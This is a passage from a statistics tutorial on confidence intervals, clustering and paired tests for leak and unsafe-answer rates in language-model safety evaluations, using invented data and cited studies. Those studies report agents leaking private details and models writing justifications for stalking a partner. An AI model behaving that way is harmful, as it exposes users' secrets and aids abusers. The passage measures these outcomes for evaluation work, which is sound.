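The choice of prior also matters most when there are no leaks. Brown and colleagues recommend the Jeffreys prior as an alternative to Wilson's method for samples of 40 or fewer. This prior is a beta distribution with both parameters equal to one half, so it puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1. For no leaks in 100, it gives an upper limit of 2.5%. Brown and colleagues note that the Jeffreys limit is too low when there are no leaks, and their modified version uses the Clopper–Pearson limit instead.

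Researchers don't need to program any of this. In Python's SciPy library, `binomtest(12, 100).proportion_ci(method="wilson")` returns Wilson's interval, and leaving out the method returns Clopper–Pearson's.

### What zero leaks rule out

Safety researchers often hope to see no leaks at all, and the formulas become simple in that case. Setting $\hat p$ to 0 in Wilson's equation leaves $p^2=z^2p(1-p)/n$. One solution is zero and the other is

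$$p=\frac{z^2}{n+z^2}$$

If none of 100 answers leaks, the upper limit of the 95% Wilson interval is 3.84/103.84, or 3.7%. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit is 3.6%, the leak rate $p$ at which the probability of 100 clean answers in a row, $(1-p)^{100}$, equals 0.025.

A third figure, 3%, comes from the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of answers. This instead approximates the solution to $(1-p)^n=0.05$, using −3 for the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close. For 100 answers, the precise solution is 2.95%.

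The rule of three gives a lower figure because it is a one-sided bound. It places the whole 5% chance of error at the upper end, while the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval allows 2.5% at each end. If the true leak rate were above 3%, fewer than 5% of experiments with 100 answers would have no leaks. Wilson's 3.7% also comes from a two-sided interval, but its coverage is only approximately 95%.

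A researcher should choose between a one-sided bound and a two-sided interval before seeing the results. Someone who reports a two-sided interval when there are leaks but switches to the one-sided rule of three when there are none can report a range that misses the true leak rate more than 5% of the time.

Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, tested whether 18 models replace practical help with comforting words. On 130 benchmark scenarios that they designed to provoke this failure, the observed failure rates ranged from 0.0% to 37.7%. For a model with no observed failures, an upper limit is more informative than the 0.0% rate. If the 130 outcomes are assumed to be independent, Wilson's formula gives an upper limit of 2.9%, and the rule of three gives 2.3%.

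These limits assume the labels are correct. If a judge raises no false alarms but misses a tenth of all leaks, and it finds no leaks in 100 answers, the rule-of-three upper bound on the true leak rate rises from 3% to about 3.3%.

### How often the intervals contain the true rate

Agresti and Coull calculated the coverage of nominal 95% intervals at every true rate and averaged it, giving each rate from 0% to 100% the same weight:

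| Trials | Textbook | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64.1% | 95.5% | 99.0% |
| 15 | 81.9% | 95.3% | 98.0% |
| 30 | 87.5% | 95.2% | 97.3% |
| 50 | 90.1% | 95.2% | 96.9% |
| 100 | 92.2% | 95.1% | 96.5% |

Averaged over all possible leak rates with equal weight, the 95% Wilson interval contains the true rate close to 95% of the time even with five trials, while the textbook interval still falls short with 100. The Clopper–Pearson interval is wider than it needs to be, so it contains the true rate more than 95% of the time. Equal weights are not ideal for safety work, since few researchers expect a leak rate of 60% to be as likely as one of 3%, but Agresti and Coull got similar results when they put most of the weight on rates around 10%.

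Bowyer and colleagues reached the same ranking in a simulation designed for language-model benchmarks. They drew 100 true rates uniformly between 0 and 1 and, for each rate, generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), 80,000 in all. For every dataset they computed intervals at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5%, and they measured each method's coverage, which is how often its intervals contained the true rate. Coverage for the Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to the stated confidence level at all four sizes. The textbook interval's coverage fell well below that level in small samples.

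The bootstrap had the same problem, although many researchers regard it as a safe default because it doesn't rely on a formula for the standard error. It draws new samples from the observed data, with replacement, and uses the spread of their averages as the interval. If the data contain no leaks, neither do the new samples, so the interval again runs from 0% to 0%. Bowyer and colleagues drew 10,000 new samples each time, so the problem was not caused by drawing too few.

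Their comparison slightly favours the Bayesian method, because they drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the method used as its prior. When they drew the rates from narrower distributions, including one centred on about 17%, the Bayesian intervals were too wide in small samples, but this error shrank quickly as the samples grew. Wilson's interval needs no prior, so there is no choice of prior to justify in a report.

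Bowyer and colleagues warn against the textbook interval for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred questions but accept it for benchmarks with thousands. For leak rates, however, the expected number of leaks matters more than the number of answers, and it is small for any model that rarely leaks. The sudden drop at 592 trials occurred where the expected number of leaks was about three. With 1,000 answers and a true leak rate of 0.1%, more than a third of experiments would have no leaks, and their textbook intervals would have zero width.

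### When an average is not enough

A 95% Wilson interval has about the right coverage on average, but its coverage falls below 95% at some true rates. Coverage is lowest when the true rate is very close to 0 or 1. For 100 trials, Agresti and Coull found a minimum coverage of 83.8%, at a true rate of about 0.2%. One leak in 100 gives a Wilson interval from 0.18% to 5.4%, so if the true rate is just under 0.18%, the interval contains it only when there are no leaks, which happens in about 84% of experiments. A larger sample moves this minimum closer to a true rate of zero but does not raise it.

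With 100 trials, the Wilson interval's coverage is below 90% for only 0.2% of all possible rates, but a very safe model might have a leak rate in that range. The errors there are fairly harmless, because the interval lies above the true rate and makes the model look slightly worse than it is. For anyone who needs the lower limit, Brown and colleagues offer a modified interval that corrects the problem. For one leak in 100 trials, it starts at 0.05% instead of 0.18%.

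For a safety claim, the dangerous error is an upper limit below the true leak rate. Direct calculation for 100 answers and true rates up to 20% shows that Wilson's upper limit is too low in at most about 2.8% of experiments. This is slightly more than the 2.5% that a two-sided 95% interval is designed to miss at each end.

Replacing 1.96 with 1.645 to turn Wilson's method into a one-sided 95% bound is riskier. With no leaks in 100, this gives an upper bound of 2.6%, below the 2.95% from the binomial calculation. A model with a true leak rate of 2.7% would produce 100 clean answers about 6.5% of the time, and each time the bound would be below the true rate. Brown and colleagues warn that one-sided intervals behave differently from two-sided ones because the skew of the binomial distribution affects them more.

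Some claims need a confidence level that holds whatever the true rate is. A developer might promise a customer that an assistant leaks in fewer than 10% of conversations of a certain kind, or require this before release. An exact method is better for such claims, usually as a one-sided upper bound, because only a leak rate above the limit matters. For the invented 4 leaks in 100, the exact one-sided 95% bound is 8.9%, which would support the claim if the scenarios represent those conversations. Researchers decide how many items a stricter claim needs when they plan the experiment.

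Statisticians disagree about using exact intervals more widely. Brown and colleagues call Clopper–Pearson's interval "wastefully conservative" and advise against it unless the guarantee is essential. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) acknowledges this criticism but lists recent studies that still use exact intervals. For 12 leaks in 100 answers, Clopper–Pearson's interval is 13.7 percentage points wide, compared with 12.8 for Wilson's. At this sample size, a reader gives up little by choosing Clopper–Pearson's for its guarantee or Wilson's for the best description of a typical cell.

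### Wilson intervals in a current leak study

In AgentCIScope, Guo and colleagues give a Wilson interval for the share of tasks on which each agent leaked. With 936 tasks, the interval is 29.6% to 35.5% for the agent that leaked least often (32.5%) and 92.8% to 95.7% for the one that leaked most often (94.4%). The second interval extends slightly further below the observed rate than above it because the Wilson method pulls the interval's centre towards 50%. The textbook formula would give 29.5% to 35.5% and 93.0% to 95.9%, so the choice of method hardly matters with this many tasks and leaks.

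The choice of interval matters more in the paper's checks of its labels, which used smaller samples. A human annotator and the language-model judge agreed on whether there was a leak in 46 of 50 tasks (92%). The paper's interval, which matches Wilson's formula, is 81.2% to 96.8%, while the textbook interval would be 84.5% to 99.5%. The annotator also agreed with the test designers on 179 of the 180 details they had marked as acceptable to share. For that result, the textbook interval would extend to 100.5%, while the published one stops at 99.9%.

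Each of these intervals describes one rate. Comparing two agents takes an interval for the difference, which Newcombe's method builds from two Wilson intervals.

The 936 tasks also come from only 212 cases. Guo and colleagues wrote several versions of the instructions for most cases but kept the people, the documents and the protected details the same. An agent that leaks a detail under one version is probably more likely to leak it under another. Wilson's formula treats all 936 outcomes as independent, so the published intervals are probably too narrow for claims about new cases.

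## Repeated answers and related items

Repeated answers to one item raise the same problem as AgentCIScope's related tasks. The intervals for the invented experiment have so far used only the first answer to each item, but model A answered every item five times. Suppose it leaked in 60 of the 500 answers it gave without the warning. The observed leak rate is still 12%, and Wilson's formula with $n=500$ gives an interval of 9.4% to 15.1%, compared with 7.0% to 19.8% for the first answers alone.

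The narrower interval would be right if the 500 answers were independent, but the leaks are too concentrated for that:

| Leaks in five answers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of items (invented) | 67 | 19 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Expected if answers were independent | 52.8 | 36.0 | 9.8 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

If answers were independent, only about one item in a thousand would leak four or five times out of five. The invented data contain four such items in a hundred. A sixth answer to one of them would probably be another leak, so it would add little information about scenarios in general, and an answer to a new scenario would add more.

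### Variation between items and within them

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the score on each question into two parts. One is the average score that the model would get on that question over unlimited attempts, and the other is the random deviation of a particular attempt from that average. For leaks, the average is $p_i$, the probability of a leak on item $i$. The variances of the two parts add up to the variance of a single outcome:

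$$p(1-p)=\sigma_b^2+\mu_w$$

Here $p$ is the generalized leak rate, and $\sigma_b^2$ and $\mu_w$ are the variances between and within items, as before. Averaging five repeats divides $\mu_w$ by five but does not change $\sigma_b^2$.

In the invented data, $\sigma_b^2$ is about 0.032 and $\mu_w$ about 0.074, so going from one answer per item to five cuts the variance of the observed rate by 56%. Treating the answers as 500 independent trials would overstate this cut as 80%.

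Miller considers a case where the model's probability of answering an item correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items. Compared with one answer per item, two reduce the variance by a third, four by a half and six by five ninths. Even unlimited answers could not reduce it by more than two thirds. Dividing a budget between items and repeats is a decision for the planning stage.

### The intraclass correlation and the design effect

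The intraclass correlation, written $\rho$, is the correlation between two outcomes from the same item. On the 0/1 scale, it is the share of the total variance that lies between items:

$$\rho=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\mu_w}=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{p(1-p)}$$

If $\rho$ is 0, all items have the same leak rate, and repeating an item is as informative as adding a new one. If $\rho$ is 1, each item either always leaks or never does, so repeating an item adds no information.

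A researcher can estimate $\rho$ by comparing pairs of answers to the same item. Five answers to an item make ten pairs, so the invented cell has 1,000 same-item pairs. Both answers leak in 46 of them, or 4.6%. If the answers were independent, both would leak in 0.12 × 0.12, or 1.44%, of pairs. The difference is the covariance, and dividing it by the variance of a single outcome gives $\rho$ = (0.046 − 0.0144)/0.1056, or 0.30. Another answer to the same item therefore leaks 38% of the time if the first one leaks and about 8% of the time if it doesn't.

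The design effect is the factor by which this dependence multiplies the variance of the observed rate. With $m$ outcomes from each item, every outcome has a correlation of $\rho$ with $m-1$ others. Adding those covariances to the variance of the independent case gives

$$\text{design effect}=1+(m-1)\rho$$

For five answers and $\rho$ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. Dividing 500 by 2.2 gives an effective sample size of about 227, the number of independent answers that would estimate the leak rate equally precisely. Putting 12% and 227 into Wilson's formula gives an interval of 8.4% to 16.9%. The interval that ignored the dependence, 9.4% to 15.1%, would contain the true rate only about 81% of the time. Repeating the items still improved precision, since one answer per item would have given a sample size of only 100. However, even unlimited repeats of these 100 items would not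 raise the effective sample size above 100/0.3, or about 333.

A Wilson interval on an effective sample size is approximate because the design effect corrects the binomial variance used in Wilson's derivation but not the shape of the distribution. A few items that leak repeatedly make high totals more likely than they would be under a binomial distribution with 227 trials. The formula also assumes that $\rho$ is known, but it is usually estimated from the same data. In this example, an error in $\rho$ has a limited effect on the interval, which would be 8.7% to 16.3% if $\rho$ were 0.2 and 8.1% to 17.4% if it were 0.4.

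If there are no leaks, the data contain no information about $\rho$. If none of the 500 answers leaked, Wilson's upper limit would be 0.8% with independent answers, 1.7% with $\rho$ = 0.3 and 3.7% with $\rho$ = 1, where the effective sample size is the number of items. Unless there is evidence about $\rho$ from similar experiments, 3.7% is the safest limit to report. Values from other tests may be a poor guide. In a 2026 post on its engineering blog, the job-search company Indeed compared two ways of prompting several small models on a multiple-choice benchmark, and its estimates of $\rho$ ranged from about 0 to 0.9.

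### One score per item

The simplest remedy is to average the five answers to each item and analyse the 100 averages. Their standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{100}$ is 2.2 percentage points, so a normal-approximation interval runs from 7.8% to 16.2%. This calculation needs no estimate of $\rho$ because the spread of the averages includes both the variation between items and the variation between answers to the same item.

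Each item's score has to be the average across its answers. Some researchers instead record a majority verdict or count an item as a leak if any answer leaked. In the invented data, 8 of 100 items leak in most of their answers and 33 leak at least once. Neither rate estimates the 12% chance that a single answer leaks.

Indeed tested majority voting in a simulation of a model that sorts inputs into four categories and is right 70% of the time. Intervals based on the most common answer contained 70% in only 6.7% of experiments with three answers per input, and in none with five. Majority voting makes such a model more accurate, so the intervals were centred on the accuracy of the majority vote, which is higher than 70%.

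If no item leaks, the standard error of the averages is zero, as in the textbook interval.

### Clustered standard errors

A clustered standard error uses every answer but allows answers in the same group, or cluster, to be correlated. If $y_{ic}$ is outcome $i$ in cluster $c$ and there are $n$ outcomes in total, it is

$$SE_{\text{clustered}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_i (y_{ic}-\hat p)\Big)^2}$$

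The inner sum adds up the deviations within a cluster before squaring them. Unrelated deviations tend to cancel, but deviations with the same sign accumulate and increase the standard error.

In the invented data each item is a cluster, and the inner sum for an item with $k$ leaks is $k-0.6$, because an item's five answers contain 0.6 leaks on average. The squares of these sums add up to 116 over the 100 items. The standard error is therefore $\sqrt{116}/500$, or 2.2 points, compared with 1.5 points for 500 independent answers. The design effect and the item averages give the same result, as they always do when every item has the same number of answers. The clustered formula is more useful when items have different numbers of answers, for example because some answers were cut off.

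Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors on three public benchmarks, using models made by Anthropic:

| Benchmark | Related questions | Ordinary error (points) | Clustered error (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Several about one passage | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | One maths problem in ten languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | Several about one passage | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

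DROP and RACE-H both test reading comprehension, but DROP has about 16 questions per passage and RACE-H about three, so dependence between questions on the same passage can have less effect in RACE-H. For MGSM, squaring 1.88 gives a design effect of 3.5. With ten versions of each problem, that implies a $\rho$ of about 0.28.

The clustered formula needs many clusters because it estimates the variation between clusters from those in the sample. It needs even more when leaks are rare. The four invented items with four or five leaks account for nearly half of the 116, so a sample that missed them would have a lower leak rate and a much smaller standard error. An experiment with 100 items can therefore behave like one with far fewer.

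### Resampling whole items

The bootstrap can also account for the grouping if the researcher resamples whole items, each with all five answers, rather than individual answers. The same procedure works for statistics whose standard error has no convenient formula.

It might seem that the answers within each chosen item need resampling too, since the model's randomness is part of the uncertainty. Indeed's simulation included this variant and another that kept one random answer per chosen item. The results below are for 200 inputs with five answers each, over 2,000 simulated experiments:

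| What the bootstrap resamples | Coverage of 95% interval | Average width (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole inputs with all their answers | 95.2% | 5.9 |
| Inputs, then answers within them | 98.9% | 7.8 |
| Inputs, with one random answer each | 100.0% | 12.7 |

Resampling whole inputs, with all five answers to each, is enough because the observed answers already include the model's randomness. Resampling the answers within each input as well counts that randomness roughly twice. Keeping only one answer per input gives the uncertainty of an experiment without repeats, even though the estimate uses all five.

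The simulation was an easy test because its $\rho$ was only about 0.025, its design effect was only 1.1, and it had ample inputs. In its post, Indeed argues that resampling whole inputs targets the right variance for any $\rho$, and that the alternatives become less wasteful as $\rho$ rises. Field and Welsh (2007), cited in the post, used far fewer clusters and found that resampling whole clusters consistently underestimated the variance. Like the ordinary bootstrap, this method also fails when nothing leaks.

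### A beta-binomial model

The last remedy models the differences between items explicitly, by assuming that the leak probabilities $p_i$ follow a beta distribution. Its mean $\theta$ is the leak rate of interest, and a second parameter $d$ controls how similar the items are. The number of leaks on an item then has a beta-binomial distribution, and the intraclass correlation $\rho$ is $1/(d+1)$. With a mean of 12% and $\rho$ = 0.3, the model predicts 68 items with no leaks, 16 with one leak and 3 or 4 with four or five leaks, compared with 67, 19 and 4 in the invented data.

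Bowyer and colleagues fit this model with a Bayesian method that takes about ten lines of code. It draws 10,000 pairs of $\theta$ and $d$ from a prior, weights each pair by how probable it makes the observed counts, and resamples the pairs using those weights. The middle 95% of the resampled values of $\theta$ form the interval. This interval does not shrink to zero width when there are no leaks, although its upper limit then depends heavily on the prior for $d$.

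In simulated tests with 2, 6, 20 or 60 clusters of five questions, the ordinary bell-curve interval contained the true rate too rarely, as expected. Intervals based on the clustered standard error had the same problem when there were few clusters. Only the Bayesian clustered model had the right coverage at every size.

As in Bowyer and colleagues' simulation for a single rate, the Bayesian model had an advantage because its priors matched the simulated data. The dependence was also strong, with a typical $\rho$ of about 0.6. In further simulations with other distributions of the true rate, they found that Bayesian coverage was generally no lower than that of the bell-curve methods. With 100 items and a moderate number of leaks, using one of these methods matters much more than which one is used.

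The beta-binomial model can fail if the items' leak rates don't follow a beta distribution, for instance if there are two kinds of scenario with a gap between their leak rates. It also allows only one level of grouping, whereas a mixed-effects logistic model, which gives each item a random effect, can include several.

### Items made from one source

Different items can be related too. A researcher who needs 100 scenarios may write 20 templates and fill each with five sets of names and secrets, or ask a language model for five paraphrases of each of 20 originals. If model A leaks on one version of a template or original, it will probably leak on others.

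Suppose the 100 invented scenarios came from 20 templates in this way, and $\rho$ is 0.3 for first answers to scenarios from the same template. The effective sample size is then about 45, and the interval for 12 leaks in 100 widens from 7.0%–19.8% to 5.4%–24.5%. If the researcher also uses the five repeats, each template has 25 answers. The analysis should then cluster by template, because clustering by item would treat the five scenarios from one template as independent.

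Paraphrasing a question makes the result less dependent on one choice of words, but it doesn't add a new situation. Kaplan's tests of whether a model's behaviour has drifted include two sets of 30 original questions, with six paraphrases of each. Every model answers each paraphrase twice, giving 360 answers per model in each set. Kaplan treats the original question as the independent unit and calculates his intervals by resampling the originals, each with all its answers, 10,000 times.

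These corrections require a column in the data table that records each item's source. They can't help if all the items come from the same source. If a language model wrote all 100 scenarios from a single prompt, the scenarios may resemble one another more than real conversations do, and a comparison between groups can't reveal this because there is only one group.

### Setting the temperature to zero

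Temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. Researchers sometimes set it to 0 to remove noise. The model then always picks the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), so repeated answers should be identical. If they are, $\rho$ is 1, the design effect for five repeats is 5, and the effective sample size is the number of items.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce variance. In his example of true-or-false questions, the model's chances of answering correctly at the normal temperature are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the variance between questions is 1/12. At temperature 0, chances above one half become 1 and those below become 0. This removes the variation within questions but triples the variance between them to 1/4, which equals the total variance of a single answer at the normal temperature. Averaging repeated answers reduces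 the total variance at the normal temperature, but not at temperature 0, where the repeats are identical.

Temperature 0 can also change the rate itself. In a second example, the chances of a correct answer are spread evenly between one third and 1, and temperature 0 raises the average score from 67% to 75%. For leaks, the change may well go the other way. If temperature 0 produced the more common outcome on each invented item, only the 8 items that leak in most of their answers would leak, and the rate would be 8% instead of 12%. A company that tested at temperature 0 but ran its product at a higher temperature would then underestimate its leaks. Real models choose one token at a time, however, so choosing the most probable token at each step may not lead to the more common outcome.

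Setting the temperature to 0 does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from the selection of items. Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Fair Like Us?*, an audit of how language models judge the division of scarce resources. They used temperature 0 wherever a model allowed it, and they note that error bars from repeated runs are uninformative for models that answer deterministically. They set out to measure uncertainty over test cases and participants.

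The Wilson intervals published by Han and colleagues may be too narrow because they treat all of a model's responses as independent. Each model played 150 participants and answered ten questions as each one, giving 1,500 responses. But a participant's ten answers share a chat history, and there were only 372 different questions. For Phi-4-14B, which agreed with the human answer 67.4% of the time, the published interval is 65.0% to 69.7%. A within-participant correlation of $\rho = 0.1$ would widen it to about 64.1% to 70.6%. Han and colleagues also checked their main claims with a mixed-effects logistic regression over participants, which is a better basis for them than the intervals.

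Temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers from a commercial service, because hardware, the way requests are grouped and the behaviour of the provider's interface can all change the output.

### A shared judge or prompt

If one language model labels all the answers, its labelling biases affect all 4,000 invented outcomes. The outcomes are in effect a single cluster, so they can't be used to estimate how much the leak rate would change with another judge. Using a single wording of the system prompt likewise gives no estimate of how much the rate would change with another wording.

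Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimates how much uncertainty such choices add. One experiment took 141 answers from four models to hazardous prompts and had three judge models label each as safe or unsafe. The judges worked with five wordings of their instructions, at three temperatures, eight times each, which made 50,760 labels. Disagreement between judges about particular answers accounted for 44% of the total variance. The wording of the instructions and the temperature each accounted for less than 5%. (The 44% is on the 0/1 scale. A logistic model of the same data puts it at 87%, so a share of variance means little without its scale.)

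Kaplan summarizes the paper as finding that the usual standard errors are 40% to 60% too small. Two results in the April 2026 version fall in that range. The ordinary standard error was 43% smaller than the corrected one for the safety labels and 57% smaller for MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions, so the corrected errors were 1.8 and 2.3 times as large. In a third application, which rated political ideology on a five-point scale, nominal 95% intervals covered the true value only 49% of the time. Intervals with that coverage are typically about a third of the proper width, so the standard errors there were probably more than 60% too small.

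The range is not a general correction for repeated answers. For MMLU, Messing calculated the ordinary error from item averages under one set-up, so it already allowed for repeats. It omitted variation from the choice of prompt and tested model, and variation between models doesn't belong in an interval for one named model. Doubling every standard error because of these figures could easily overcorrect or undercorrect. Running part of the experiment with other judges and prompt wordings would show how much they affect the leak rate being measured.

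Adding more items cannot make up for using only one judge and one prompt. In a simulation based on three judge models' scores for pairs of chatbot answers, Messing found that intervals based on one judge and one prompt had reasonable coverage with 100 pairs but only 78% with 2,000. The extra pairs narrowed the interval around the result for that judge and prompt, but the interval was meant to cover the average over three judges and five prompts.

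The opposite shortcut is to keep the items fixed and measure only how much the score changes between runs. This suits a claim about those exact items, but Messing advises readers to treat such intervals as lower bounds on the uncertainty. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of 89 computer tasks, the published intervals reflect only variation between reruns, and they don't overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard. When the intervals also account for variation between tasks and between the programs that connect a model to the computer, they overlap for all 16 pairs.

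## Comparing two conditions or two models on the same items

Overlapping intervals, like those for neighbouring models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, do not show that two rates are the same. In the invented experiment, model A's interval is 7.0% to 19.8% without the warning and 1.6% to 9.8% with it. These intervals overlap, but the data are still fairly good evidence that the warning reduces leaks.

Two 95% intervals don't overlap only if the gap between the rates exceeds the sum of the two facing half-widths. This is too strict a test for a difference, because two independent estimates are rarely both far off in opposite directions. If each rate has a standard error of $s$, their difference has a standard error of $\sqrt2\,s$, so a 95% interval for the difference excludes zero when the gap exceeds $1.96\sqrt2\,s$, or about $2.8s$. The separate intervals don't overlap until the gap exceeds about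 $3.9s$. When the true rates are equal, a gap that large occurs in only about 0.6% of experiments, while the interval for the difference excludes zero in 5%. Intervals that don't overlap are therefore strong evidence of a difference, but overlap doesn't show whether the rates differ.

The same thing happened when Latif and colleagues switched reasoning on in Qwen3-4B. Without reasoning, 268 of 1,635 answers to harmful requests were unsafe; with reasoning, 304 of 1,605 were. The Wilson intervals, 14.7% to 18.3% and 17.1% to 20.9%, overlap. But on the 1,604 prompts that the model answered in both modes, the unsafe rate rose by 3.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 4.9.

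### McNemar's test

McNemar's test uses only the discordant items, whose outcomes differ between the two conditions. Model A has 12 discordant scenarios, of which ten leak only without the warning and two leak only with it. The 86 scenarios that never leak and the two that leak in both conditions add equally to both leak rates, so they cannot explain a difference between the rates.

The null hypothesis is that the leak rate is the same in both conditions. If so, a discordant item is equally likely to fall either way, like a fair coin. The number of the 12 that leak only without the warning then has a binomial distribution with a probability of one half, and the chance of 10 or more is

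$$\frac{\binom{12}{10}+\binom{12}{11}+\binom{12}{12}}{2^{12}}=\frac{66+12+1}{4096}=0.0193$$

A 10–2 split in the other direction would be just as surprising, so the two-sided test doubles this probability to 0.039. This is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. It is not the probability that the warning does nothing. By convention, researchers call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

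The p-value depends on how many scenarios leaked in both conditions, as well as on the totals of 12 and 4 leaks. If all four scenarios that leaked with the warning had also leaked without it, the split would be 8–0 and the p-value 0.008. If none of them had, the split would be 12–4 and the p-value 0.077.

The test depends on discordant items, and safe models produce few. If five discordant items all favour the warning, the p-value is 2/32, or 0.06, so a result needs at least six to be significant at the 0.05 level. A warning that cut a model's leaks from 5 in 100 to none would not be significant. The test's power, its chance of detecting a real effect, depends largely on the number of discordant items.

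The exact test is also slightly cautious because counts are whole numbers. With 12 discordant items, only a split of 10–2 or wider is significant, which happens by chance 3.9% of the time rather than 5%. Near the threshold, the test and an interval can lead to different conclusions. Latif and colleagues report a 1.7-point rise in Qwen3-8B's unsafe rate, with a bootstrap interval of 0.06 to 3.44, which just excludes zero, but an exact p-value of 0.0535. They do not call the result significant, and the evidence is weak by either measure.

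### An interval for the difference

The p-value does not say how much the warning helps. If $b$ items leak only without the warning and $c$ only with it, the estimated fall is $(b-c)/n$, or 8 percentage points for model A. Each item contributes a difference of 1, 0 or −1, and the standard error of the average difference is approximately

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

For model A, this is $\sqrt{12-0.64}/100$, or 3.4 points, so the large-sample 95% interval runs from 1.4 to 14.6 points.

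If the two conditions had used different scenarios, there would be no pairs to analyse. Newcombe's method, published in 1998, then builds an interval from the two Wilson intervals. Write $l_1$ and $u_1$ for the Wilson limits of the first rate and $l_2$ and $u_2$ for those of the second. The limits for the difference $d$ are

$$d-\sqrt{(\hat p_1-l_1)^2+(u_2-\hat p_2)^2}\quad\text{and}\quad d+\sqrt{(u_1-\hat p_1)^2+(\hat p_2-l_2)^2}$$

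The method takes the square root of the sum of the two squared distances, as for independent standard errors. For 12 and 4 leaks, the lower limit is 8 − √(5.0² + 5.8²) = 0.3 points, and the upper limit is 16.2. This interval excludes zero, so judging by overlap would have been a mistake even without pairing.

With few discordant items, the large-sample paired interval has the same flaw as the textbook interval for one rate. If no item changed its outcome, it would run from 0 to 0. Tango's score interval, also from 1998, fixes this by applying Wilson's idea to paired data. It contains every difference that a score test would not reject. For model A, it runs from 1.4 to 15.8 points. For 100 items with none discordant, it runs from −3.7 to 3.7 points, and 3.7% is also Wilson's upper limit for no leaks in 100. Bonett and Price proposed an interval that is easier to calculate by hand. It adds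 1 to $b$, 1 to $c$ and 2 to $n$ before using the large-sample formula, and gives 0.8 to 14.9 points for model A.

### What pairing gains

The variance of a paired difference is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)}{n}$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the outcomes of one item in the two conditions, or for two models. Without pairing, the covariance term is missing. When the same items tend to leak in both conditions, the covariance is positive and pairing makes the interval narrower. For model A, it cuts the variance by 21% and the width of the large-sample interval by 11%. For Qwen3-4B, it cuts the variance by about 60%.

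If the two sets of outcomes have equal variance, pairing them by item cuts the variance of the difference by a proportion equal to their correlation. For an example with a correlation of 0.5, Miller reports a cut of one third, but his formula gives one half, from 1/6 to 1/12. He recommends publishing the correlation next to each difference.

Pairing helps little when two models leak on unrelated scenarios. It also helps little when each leak is mostly due to chance, because an item that leaks once may well not leak again. Low leak rates tend to reduce the benefit further, since few items can leak in both conditions. Still, pairing requires no extra data if the experiment already uses the same items.

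Averaging repeated answers to the same item reduces random variation. With five answers per item in each condition, the researcher subtracts each item's two leak rates and analyses the 100 differences. Applying McNemar's test to the 500 pairs of answers would treat the repeats as independent. A sign-flip permutation test avoids this by reversing the sign of each item's difference at random, many times, and counting how often the average is at least as far from zero as the observed one. If each item has one answer per condition and the test uses every possible pattern of signs, it is the exact McNemar test.

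Latif and colleagues found that comparing models on one answer per prompt can depend heavily on chance. They retrained VibeThinker-3B to make it safer, using GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, for one version. They compared that version with the original on 200 prompts, with one answer each, and ran the comparison twice with the same recorded settings. The difference in unsafe rates was +3.0 percentage points in the first run and −5.5 in the second. With eight answers per prompt, the difference was −0.2 points, with an interval of −1.9 to 1.6 from a bootstrap that kept all the models' answers to each prompt together.

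### Differences, ratios and odds ratios

The difference between two leak rates, which statisticians call the risk difference, is one of three common ways to express an effect. The risk ratio divides one rate by the other, and the odds ratio divides the odds. The three can give very different impressions of the same warning:

| Leak rate without and with a warning | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
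|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% and 0.1% | 0.2 points | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 12% and 4% (model A) | 8 points | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 90% and 30% | 60 points | 3.0 | 21 |

At low leak rates, the odds ratio is close to the risk ratio because nearly all answers are non-leaks. At high rates, it is much larger, and a reader who took 21 to mean "21 times as likely" would be badly wrong. (The 3.3 compares the two overall rates, whereas the odds ratio within an item, which for model A is 10/2 or 5, is closer to what a mixed-effects model estimates.)

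The risk difference shows how many leaks the warning prevents per hundred conversations, which is usually what a company needs to know. At low rates, it can make a useful warning look trivial. A fall from 0.3% to 0.1% is only 0.2 percentage points, but it removes two thirds of the leaks. A ratio shows that reduction but does not show how rare the leaks were. Reporting both rates next to the effect solves most of this problem, because readers can see both the size of the reduction and how rare the leaks were.

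Ratios also depend heavily on the smaller count. Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026), in *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, asked six AI systems to write fictional first-person justifications for digital abuse, such as secretly tracking a woman's location, and varied the speaker's relationship to the victim. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with 30 of 320 prompts when the victim was a wife or live-in partner and with 1 of 320 when she was a stranger, a risk ratio of 30. One more compliant answer about a stranger would have halved the ratio to 15, while the difference in compliance rates would have fallen only from 9.1 to 8.8 percentage points.

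An interval makes this fragility visible, provided that the method is sound. For the risk ratio, Lyu and colleagues describe a shortcut under Newcombe's name. It divides the lower Wilson limit of one rate by the upper Wilson limit of the other, and then the reverse. Newcombe's square-and-add method works differently. Because the logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, one can take the logarithms of the rates and their Wilson limits, apply the formula for a difference, and convert the result back. The two methods give these 95% intervals:

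| Counts | Risk ratio | Dividing the limits | Square-and-add |
|---|---|---|---|
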